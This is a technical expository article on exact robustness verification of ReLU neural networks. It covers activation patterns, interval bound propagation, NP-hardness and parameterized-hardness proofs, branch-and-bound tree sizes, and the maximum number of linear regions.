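# Exact verification of neural network robustness through activation patterns, and why its cost grows with depth and width

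## ReLU networks, activation patterns and the robustness question

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about trained neural networks. The most common such statement is robustness, which means that no small change to an input, such as a slight shift in the brightness of each pixel of a photograph, changes the class the network assigns to it. Attack programs search for such changes by following the network's gradients, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of a handwritten eight on which an attack of 200 gradient steps with 10 random restarts failed. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two. Exact verification either proves that no such change exists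 or finds one, but in the worst case its computing time can double with every neuron added.

### Networks, margins and robustness

A feedforward network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, the bias; the resulting number z is its pre-activation. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) the neuron then outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is above 0 and passes through unchanged, and inactive if the output is 0. For layer k, with weight matrix Wₖ and bias vector bₖ,

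zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and hₖ = max(0, zₖ), starting from h₀ = x.

The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of neurons in a layer, and input dimension is the number of input coordinates that may vary.

The perturbation ball around an input x₀ contains every input within a distance ε of it. Most work on exact verification measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box in which each coordinate may move up or down by at most ε. A network is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns every input in the ball the same class as x₀. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that local robustness at some inputs does not guarantee robustness at others that nobody has checked,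 and that a sensible ε for an input deep inside a class may be far too large for one near the border between two classes.

Verifiers work with margins. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, so a classifier with ten classes has nine margins at each input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, states the task as minimizing each margin over the ball. The network is robust if every minimum is positive. Because the last layer is linear, a margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Gowal and colleagues therefore bound the margin directly, which gives a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately, because both scores depend on the same hidden neurons.

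*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines what it means for a verifier to be sound and complete. A sound verifier declares a property proved only if it holds. A complete verifier never answers "unknown", and reports a violation only where one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. A typical sound but incomplete method computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the network is robust, but if it is negative, the question stays open. Complete verifiers, also called exact, always reach a proof or a counterexample given enough time, but in practice they run under a time limit, so they leave questions open too.

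### Why a fixed pattern leaves an easy problem

An activation pattern lists the state, active or inactive, of every neuron for a given input. If the pattern is fixed, the first layer's output is D₁(W₁x + b₁), where D₁ is the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron of that layer and a 0 for each inactive one. The second layer's pre-activation is then W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which is also an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). The same step works for every later layer, so every pre-activation is affine in x, and so is the margin.

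The pattern also restricts the inputs, because it imposes one linear inequality per neuron, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. Together with the sides of the box, these inequalities define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Minimizing a linear function over this polytope is a linear program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) write verification as an outer minimization over all patterns and an inner one over the inputs that fit each pattern. The inner problem is a linear program, so all the difficulty is in the outer one. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) puts this in geometric terms, describing the complexity of a ReLU network as global, with none inside a single region.

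Each neuron has two states, so with n neurons the outer minimization runs over 2ⁿ nominal patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many of these patterns fit no input, so 2ⁿ is only an upper bound on the number that can occur.

The set of inputs that share an activation pattern is usually called a linear region. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call it an activation region and reserve "linear region" for a connected set on which the network computes one linear function. A linear region in their sense can contain several activation regions, for instance where a whole layer outputs zero, and it need not be convex. For most settings of the weights, the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are very similar. The looser usage suits verification, where the inequalities come from the neurons' states.

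### Interval bounds and stable neurons

The way to rule out patterns with the least computation is to find, for each neuron, a range that its pre-activation cannot leave. Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer, starting from the box's lower and upper limits on each input coordinate. To get a neuron's lower limit, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of the corresponding input and each negative weight by the upper limit, then adds up the products and the bias. For the neuron's upper limit, it swaps the two input limits. The ReLU replaces any negative limit with 0, and the resulting limits are passed to the next layer. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations of the network.

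Call the limits L and U. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, uses them to sort neurons into three groups:

- stable active, if L ≥ 0, so that the neuron always passes its input on;
- stable inactive, if U ≤ 0, so that it always outputs 0;
- unstable, if L < 0 < U.

A stable neuron needs no case distinction. The verifier can replace a stable active neuron's ReLU with the identity function and delete a stable inactive neuron, as *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes. If U neurons remain unstable (U is now a count), the number of nominal patterns falls from 2ⁿ to 2ᵁ. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clip-and-Verify* that each additional stabilized neuron halves the worst-case computation.

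Smaller balls leave fewer neurons unstable. Katz and colleagues give this as the main reason local robustness is so much easier to check than a property of the whole input space. In tests of Reluplex, an early exact verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) took 6 seconds to prove robustness around one input at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1. Unstable neurons probably don't explain all of this difference, because a larger ball also brings the worst case closer to a change of class, which leaves less margin for the proof.

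### A network with three neurons

A small example shows all of this at once. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], the ball of radius 1 around the origin, and let the margin be

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 3) + 0.3.

Three neurons give 8 nominal patterns. The intervals for neurons 1 and 2 are [−2, 2] and [−3, 1], so both neurons are unstable. The interval for neuron 3 is [1, 5], so it is stable active and its ReLU leaves its input unchanged throughout the box. This leaves 4 patterns. The pattern with neuron 2 active and neuron 1 inactive never occurs, because neuron 2 is active only if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, which makes neuron 1 active too. Interval bounds cannot rule out this pattern because they are computed for each neuron separately.

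| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs | Margin on this region | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.6 | 0.4 at (−1, 1) |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.6 | 0.4 at (−1, 1) |
| active | active | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 1.6 | 1.5 at (0, 1) |
| inactive | active | none | | |

The true minimum is therefore 0.4, and the network is robust on the box. The worst input lies on the border between two regions, where both formulas give the same value.

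Interval bounds give a much lower figure. The outputs of the three neurons lie in [0, 2], [0, 1] and [1, 5], so the margin is at least 0 − 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.6. No input comes near this value. Reaching it would require x₁ + x₂ to be at most 0 for the first neuron and equal to 2 for the second. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls this the dependency problem, which arises because interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they come from the same inputs.

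The error also causes neurons in later layers to be misclassified. In the first hidden layer the intervals are exact, because a weighted sum over a box attains both limits. But suppose a second-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5. Its true range is [0.5, 1.5], so it is always active, but the interval method gives [−0.5, 2.5] and counts it as unstable. The number of neurons counted as unstable therefore depends on both the network and the method used to compute the bounds. A sound method may call a stable neuron unstable, but never the reverse.

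### Visiting patterns and bounding many at once

In this example, checking each activation pattern took one linear program per region and gave the exact minimum, while the interval calculation covered all patterns in a single pass but was inconclusive.

With a larger constant, interval bounds alone would have proved robustness. If we replace 0.3 with c, the true minimum is c + 0.1 and the interval bound is c − 0.9. For any c above 0.9, a single pass proves robustness without examining any activation patterns. For c between −0.1 and 0.9, the network is robust, but interval bounds cannot show it. Whether this strategy succeeds depends on how the looseness of the bound, here exactly 1, compares with the true margin.

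Verifiers use both strategies. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a verifier for the stability of control systems, visits a network's regions one by one and checks each as a separate convex problem, even though counting the regions is intractable in general. Most robustness verifiers start by computing bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the bounding methods by precision and the computation they require. Intervals are the fastest and loosest, while tighter methods enclose each unstable ReLU between straight lines, at best in a triangle. If the bounds are still too loose to decide the question, branch and bound splits the problem on the state of one neuron and bounds each half again, so it examines individual activation patterns only where necessary. Visiting regions takes more computation when more of them intersect the ball, whereas bounding takes more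 when loose bounds require more splits. Depth, width and input dimension need not affect the two in the same way.

### The networks that recur in the experiments

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers tried to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues made these networks a standard test. Each has 5 inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 6 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and 5 outputs, one for each advisory from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so margins have the opposite sign from those of a classifier that chooses the highest. Nine years later, the networks are still among the benchmarks in the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on in *The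 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The other common benchmarks are image classifiers. MNIST consists of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, with 3,072 inputs. Li and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons for MNIST and two of 256 for CIFAR-10, while the three architectures of Gowal and colleagues range from about 8,300 to 230,000 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, those experiments allow changes of 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

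Studies on images often report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given ε. This share depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a relaxation when time ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable if the relaxation also failed to prove it robust. Their figures may therefore understate how robust the networks are.

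### What different evidence can tell about cost

The strongest general results on the cost of exact verification are proofs, such as the proof that the problem is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, as is generally assumed, no algorithm can verify every network in polynomial time. But this result concerns the worst case, and trained classifiers may be very different from the networks that are hardest to verify.

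Timed runs use networks that people have actually trained, but many factors vary at once. A deeper network also tends to have more neurons, different margins and looser bounds, and the running time depends on the solver and the machine as well as the network. Experiments that alter the network give better evidence about causes. Tsay added penalties for wide bounds and unstable neurons to the training of small networks and cut the time for solving exact optimization problems over them by a factor of up to 10,000. Even there, the number of unstable neurons was not the only thing that changed, since the penalties can also tighten the bounds on neurons that stay unstable.

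Competitions compare tools under similar conditions. Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance (one network and one property, which for MNIST means one image and one ε). The results show what the best current tools can finish within those limits. They are weaker evidence of how computation grows with network size, because the time limits for a whole benchmark can total at most six hours, and proposers choose instances to fit. The correct answers are also generally not known beforehand.

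To know the correct answer in advance, one has to construct the network so that it is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) does this with pairs of neurons whose pre-activations are γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀), where γ is positive. These sum to 2γ, so at least one neuron in each pair is always active. Each can still be negative somewhere in the ball, so a relaxation that treats them separately may allow both to be inactive at once. Since the network is robust by construction, a verifier that reports a violation is wrong, and one that runs out of time has failed on a problem with a short proof. The construction does not show whether trained networks contain many such pairs.

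## Proofs that exact verification is hard in the worst case

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computing time must grow with the size of the input. For verification, the input is the network with its weights, the ball, and the margin to check. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. NP-complete problems are both in NP and NP-hard.

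Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. An input that the network misclassifies is a short certificate of a violation, because a program can easily check it. Deciding whether the network is robust is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete, and no known type of certificate stays short for every robust network. This distinction affects the length of proofs but not an exact verifier's worst-case time, because the verifier has to handle both answers.

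### Encoding a logic formula in a network

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to translate 3-SAT into it. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", each with three variables or negated variables. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Katz and colleagues used this route in 2017. They represent true as 1 and false as 0, and assemble the formula from small pieces of network known as gadgets. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, went through the proof again and set out the gadgets:

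- "Not" computes 1 − x.
- "Or" computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). If all three inputs are 0, the result is 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1.
- "And" adds up the results of all m clauses. The sum is m only if every clause holds.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the proof would be complete, because the network could output m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. But the inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints cannot restrict a real number to two separate values. For each variable x, the original proof therefore adds a gadget that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a very small ε, and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to allow only values of x close to 0 or 1.

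At x = ½ both ReLUs output 0, which is within the permitted range, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the same holds for every x between 0 and 1. Because of this error, the network would accept every formula, satisfiable or not. If every variable is ½, then every negated variable is also ½, each clause adds up to 1.5, and each "or" gadget outputs 1.

Sälzer and Lange repair this by replacing the gadget with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals |x − ½| − ½, and requiring the result to be 0. Only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy this. Katz and his co-authors had also repaired this half of the proof in a longer version of their paper.

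The proof that the problem is in NP also had a gap. It used an input that violates the property as the certificate, but nobody had shown that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron, as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, a linear program decides whether a violating input exists. If one does, a standard theorem on linear programs guarantees that there is one with few enough digits.

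The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, this argument shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With 20 ReLUs, there are at most 2²⁰, or about a million, linear programs to solve. The same bound holds if a network has many neurons but only 20 of them are unstable on the ball.

### One hidden layer is enough

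Sälzer and Lange went on to look for the simplest networks that are still hard to verify. A single hidden layer and a single output suffice. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − ReLU(1 − s₁) − … − ReLU(1 − sₘ),

where sⱼ is the sum of the three terms in clause j (x for a variable, 1 − x for a negated one) and every x lies between 0 and 1. The absolute values add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each clause that fails then subtracts 1. So y can reach n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, which makes 2n + m hidden neurons.

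With three variables and the single clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", the network has seven hidden neurons. The input (1, 0, 0) gives the maximum output of 1.5. The input (0, 0, 0) gives 0.5 because the clause fails, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

This is already a robustness problem. The permitted inputs form a ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½). If we define the margin as n/2 − y, its minimum over the ball is positive exactly when the formula has no solution. All the hidden neurons are unstable on this ball, so looking for stable neurons, which is very useful in practice, does not simplify the problem. The neurons for variables have pre-activations between −½ and ½, and those for clauses with three different variables have pre-activations between −2 and 1.

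Shrinking the ball does not by itself make the problem easy. If we divide the radius by 1,000, multiply the first layer's weights by 1,000 and adjust the biases, we get the same problem at a radius of 0.0005. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one positive and zero. It also remains NP-hard if each neuron has at most two non-zero incoming weights.

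Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the annual verification contest that uses the same idea. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas for it, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 at a binary input if that input satisfies the formula. The second is positive whenever an input is not binary, so the specification requires it to be at most 0. The largest networks, for 100 variables and 500 clauses, have 700 hidden neurons. Because the answer for each formula is known beforehand, the benchmark can detect a verifier's wrong answers.

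### Approximating the safe radius

Many users would be content with an approximation, such as a certified radius at least half the true one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proved a limit on such approximations as well. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's answer, and let r be the radius that an algorithm certifies. The approximation ratio r₀/r is 1 for an exact algorithm and larger for one that certifies a smaller radius.

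Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gives a (1 − o(1)) ln n approximation to the ℓ₁ robustness verification problem for ReLU networks with n neurons. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the theorem rules out, for example, a guaranteed ratio of 0.99 ln n. That ratio would be about 9.1 for 10,000 neurons, but the theorem concerns growth and does not give a limit for any particular network size. The proof translates the set cover problem into this verification problem. In set cover, the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element.

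The ℓ₁ distance adds up the changes in all coordinates. Most verifiers instead limit the largest change in any coordinate, so the theorem does not directly apply to the box-shaped input regions they check. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible network. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues tested their fast bounds on small trained networks and came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum change, measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

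### Networks with few inputs

The 3-SAT proofs need one input for every variable, so the number of inputs grows with the formula. Networks for control tasks often have only a few inputs, and the ACAS Xu networks have five. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) therefore study how the computing time depends on the input dimension d and the number of layers ℓ. They count the output layer, so ℓ = 3 means two hidden layers.

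One exact algorithm enumerates all linear regions, layer by layer. After each hidden layer, it stores a list of regions, each with its linear inequalities and the affine function that the network computes there. Within each region, the pre-activation of each neuron in the next layer is also affine, so the border between active and inactive is a hyperplane (a line if the input dimension d is 2, a plane if d = 3). A layer of n neurons gives at most n hyperplanes, which cut the region into at most about nᵈ pieces. The ℓ − 1 hidden layers together give at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and checking each output constraint takes one linear program per region. The total time is n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input.

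| Width n | Input dimension d | Layers ℓ | n^((ℓ−1)d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 10²⁰ |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 1.024 × 10²³ |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 10³⁰ |

Doubling the width multiplies the number of regions by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. One more input multiplies it by 10,000, and one more layer by 10 billion. At a billion regions per second, checking 10²⁰ regions would take more than 3,000 years. These figures are upper limits, and actual networks usually have far fewer regions.

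The formula is useless for images. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons, it gives a limit of 50¹⁵⁶⁸ patterns, but the network's 100 neurons have only 2¹⁰⁰ nominal patterns, about 10³⁰. The formula is informative if d is much smaller than n.

### Taking the dimension out of the exponent

Because d is in the exponent, each extra input multiplies the time by a power of the width. A better algorithm might take 2ᵈ × N³ steps, where N is the size of the instance. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, that is about 10¹² steps, compared with 10³⁰ for Nᵈ. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of this kind, where the parameter affects only a factor separate from the power of N.

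The W-hierarchy is a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, for problems that probably have no such algorithm. It is defined by the problem of deciding, given a logic circuit and a number k, whether the circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones. For W[t], no path from an input to the output may pass through more than t gates with three or more incoming wires, and the length of each path has a fixed limit. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] can be translated into it with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. Researchers widely believe that each level is strictly harder than the one before, but no one has proved it.

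The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and gives sharper lower bounds on running time. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, that is, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. P ≠ NP alone would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, for instance.

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d, even with a single hidden layer, which settles a question left open in 2025. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d) × N^(o(d)) for any function ρ, so the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d.

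### From coloured cliques to a network

The proof starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether we can choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. The difficult part is building a network with only k inputs, however large the graph is.

Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. Suppose the red nodes have numbers 1 and 2, the green ones 4 and 8, and the blue ones 13 and 21. The network has one input per colour, and setting an input to a node's number selects that node. Each node has a "spike", a function that is 1 at the node's number and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛. Each edge also has a spike, which depends on the sum of two inputs. The spike for an edge between red 1 and green 8 is at 9 and falls to 0 at a distance of ¼. No other pair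 of nodes has this sum, so it identifies the edge.

Three ReLUs make one spike. For a node with number a, the spike is

ReLU(8(x − a) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − a)) + ReLU(8(x − a) − 1).

The network adds up all the spikes. In the example, suppose edges join all three pairs among red 1, green 8 and blue 13. The input (1, 8, 13) then scores 3 for the nodes and 3 for the edges, for a total of 6. If the edge between 8 and 13 is missing, the score is 5.

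Inputs that are not whole numbers also cannot score above 5 unless the graph has a clique. A score above 5 requires all six terms to be positive, so each input must lie within ⅛ of some node's number. The sum of two inputs then lies within ¼ of the sum for those two nodes, where there is a spike only if an edge joins them. In general, the maximum score is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has a clique of k nodes and at least 1 lower if not. Subtracting a suitable constant from the score therefore gives a network whose output is positive for some input if and only if the graph has such a clique.

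The input dimension equals the number of colours, so a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would also give a fast way to find small cliques. The hidden layer has three neurons for each node and each edge. Each neuron has only a few weights, all of moderate size, so the problem stays hard even for sparse networks with small weights.

The paper's title comes from a geometric interpretation of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. Such a network is the difference between two sums of ReLUs, and each sum corresponds to a zonotope, a solid made by adding line segments. The output is positive for some input exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second.

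### What extra layers add

Froese and colleagues prove W[ℓ−1]-hardness in the input dimension for networks with any fixed number of layers ℓ ≥ 2. For three or more layers, they encode logic formulas in which "and" and "or" alternate. The k inputs give the indices of the variables that are true. The first hidden layer decodes these indices, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula. A deeper network can therefore evaluate a formula with more alternations, which corresponds to a higher level of the W-hierarchy.

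Verification is also NP-hard for networks with a single input if they may have any number of layers. The proof encodes several indices as the digits of one number. In base 10, an input of 472 stands for the indices 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer has a step at each of 100, 200, …, 900. Four of these lie at or below 472, so the steps add up to 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer extracts the 7. Each digit takes one layer, and the final layers evaluate the formula. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of layers must also remain in the exponent of the running time, even for d = 1.

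These two results do not rule out an algorithm whose exponent is the sum ℓ + d instead of the product (ℓ − 1)d. For the dimensions of ACAS Xu, d = 5 and ℓ = 7, the exponent would be 12 instead of 30. Froese and colleagues rule this out in general by spreading k digits over about √k inputs, with about √k digits each. They show that no algorithm runs in time ρ(ℓ, d) × N^(o((ℓ+d)²)). When depth and dimension grow together, the exponent must therefore grow like their product, as it does for enumeration.

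In this sense enumeration is almost optimal, but Froese and colleagues ask whether a running time of n^(cd) is possible for some constant c below 1. Halving the exponent in the example with two hidden layers would reduce the number of regions from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰, which would make the computation feasible.

Approximating the maximum output over a box is also hard. The maximum is positive if the encoded problem has a solution and at most 0 if it has none, so an algorithm that approximated it within any factor would decide whether a solution exists. The same paper proves similar results for the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change and so offers another way to certify a radius. One exception is the class of input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative. Computing their Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time if input changes are measured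 by ℓ₁ distance, and 2ᵈ times a polynomial if they are measured by the largest coordinate.

### How large a search tree must become

Branch and bound may split the problem many times before its bounds are tight enough to give an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) infers from NP-hardness that the number of subproblems can grow exponentially in the worst case. This inference is reasonable, but NP-hardness concerns computing time and does not by itself imply a bound on the number of subproblems.

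A completed search tree is a proof of robustness, and if linear programs settle all its leaves, a program can check it in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If every robust network had such a tree of polynomial size, robustness would always have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ. If they do, then for any polynomial bound, some robust networks require larger trees, however the verifier chooses which neurons to split.

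For one common combination of bounding and splitting, we can count the leaves without any such assumption. The following example adapts a standard one from integer programming. Take an odd number n of inputs (at least 3), each between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = n − ½ − (|t₁| + … + |tₙ|) + |t₁ + … + tₙ|.

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so one hidden layer of 2n + 2 neurons computes m. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs and Q the sum of the absolute values of the negative inputs. Then m = n − ½ − 2 min(P, Q). Since n is odd, at most (n − 1)/2 inputs are positive or at most (n − 1)/2 are negative, so min(P, Q) is at most (n − 1)/2. Therefore m is at least ½, and the network is robust.

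Suppose a verifier encloses each unstable ReLU separately in a triangle. This relaxation allows every |tᵢ| to count as 1, even where tᵢ is 0. With all inputs at 0, the bound on m is −½, which is inconclusive. Splitting on a neuron fixes the sign of one input. The bound stays at −½ or below as long as at most (n − 1)/2 inputs are fixed as positive and at most (n − 1)/2 as negative, because the relaxation still allows these inputs to be 1 and −1 and the rest to bring the total to 0. Splitting on the two neurons for the total does not help, because a total of 0 fits both states.

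Every branch except those with contradictory signs therefore needs at least (n + 1)/2 splits, and the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For n = 61, the network has 124 neurons and the tree has more than 2 billion leaves, although the network's robustness can be proved in a few lines. The tree is this large because the relaxation treats the neurons separately.

### Constructed networks and trained ones

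All these theorems concern families of networks constructed to be hard to verify. The clique network stores a graph in its weights, and the 3-SAT network has a pair of unstable neurons for every variable. The proofs don't imply that training produces such structures. The theorems also describe how running time grows over an infinite family, so they don't give a running time for any single network of fixed size.

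A smaller ball can make verification easier if the weights stay fixed. In the constructions, the ball covers every assignment or every choice of nodes, whereas a small ball around a photograph may leave most neurons stable. Froese and colleagues consider it difficult to say which assumptions would guarantee few regions in general, and unclear whether networks trained on real data satisfy them.

Verification time can vary widely even for a single network. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five inputs, checking whether any class's score could change by 0.03 or more within a radius of 0.018. The network passed at all five, but the sequential running times ranged from 400 to 38,161 seconds. Width, depth and input dimension were the same each time, so no formula based on these alone can account for the 95-fold difference.

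## How many activation patterns a network really has

A verifier that visits every linear region must solve at least one linear program per region, so its running time depends on how many of the 2ⁿ activation patterns actually occur. For a network with one hidden layer, an exact formula gives the maximum number that can occur.

### One hidden layer

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its pre-activation crosses 0. With two inputs, this border is a straight line, and the activation patterns correspond to the pieces into which all the lines cut the plane. If we draw the lines one at a time, the k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once. These crossings divide it into at most k segments, and each segment splits one existing piece in two, so the k-th line adds at most k pieces. For 100 neurons, the maximum is therefore 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051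 patterns, compared with about 10³⁰ possible combinations of 100 on/off states.

With d inputs, the borders are hyperplanes. The earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into pieces, just as they would cut a space with one dimension fewer. If R(n, d) is the maximum for n neurons and d inputs, then

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1), which gives R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. This is a theorem that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. The hyperplanes reach the maximum if they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Random weights and biases almost always satisfy this condition, so Hanin and Rolnick treat the count for a random one-layer network as a constant.

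For 100 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 79,375,496 regions, about 126 times fewer than the rough limit nᵈ = 10¹⁰. But if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, it gives 2ⁿ, so geometry alone doesn't rule out any patterns in a 100-neuron layer whose input is a 784-pixel image.

Inside a perturbation ball, only unstable neurons can change the activation pattern, because the border of a stable neuron does not cross the ball. If 20 of the 100 neurons are unstable, they can produce at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 patterns in a two-dimensional ball. In 784 dimensions, they can produce all 2²⁰ patterns, about a million.

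Convolutional layers have fewer regions, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of the input, so the hyperplanes are not in general position. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the exact maximum for one such layer. For example, a layer that applies ten filters to each of ten separate patches of two inputs has 100 neurons on 20 inputs. Each patch allows at most 56 patterns, so the layer has at most 56¹⁰ patterns, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. A fully connected layer of the same size can have over 2,000 times as many.

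### A second layer cuts every region again

Within one region of the first layer, the pre-activations of the second layer are affine, so the borders of its neurons are straight there too. They bend at the edge of the region, where a first-layer neuron changes state. In the worst case, 100 second-layer neurons cut each of the 5,051 regions into 5,051 pieces, giving 25,512,601 in total, whereas a single layer of 200 neurons has at most 20,101 regions. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, extended this argument to L hidden layers of width n and obtained a limit of about n^(Ld) patterns. The time needed for enumeration also depends on this limit.

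Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved a tighter limit by taking inactive neurons into account. Consider two inputs, a first layer of 2 neurons and a second layer of 100. The first layer makes four regions:

- Where both neurons are active, their outputs vary in two dimensions, and the second layer can make 5,051 pieces.
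- In each of the two regions where one neuron is active, the outputs vary only along a line, which 100 points cut into at most 101 pieces.
- Where neither is active, the output is constant, and the second layer makes no cuts.

A ReLU network with two inputs and hidden layers of 2 and 100 neurons can have at most 5,254 activation patterns if the layer of 2 comes first, and at most 5,051 × 4 = 20,204 if the layer of 100 comes first. Serra and his co-authors call this the bottleneck effect, since a narrow early layer limits how finely all later layers can divide the input space.

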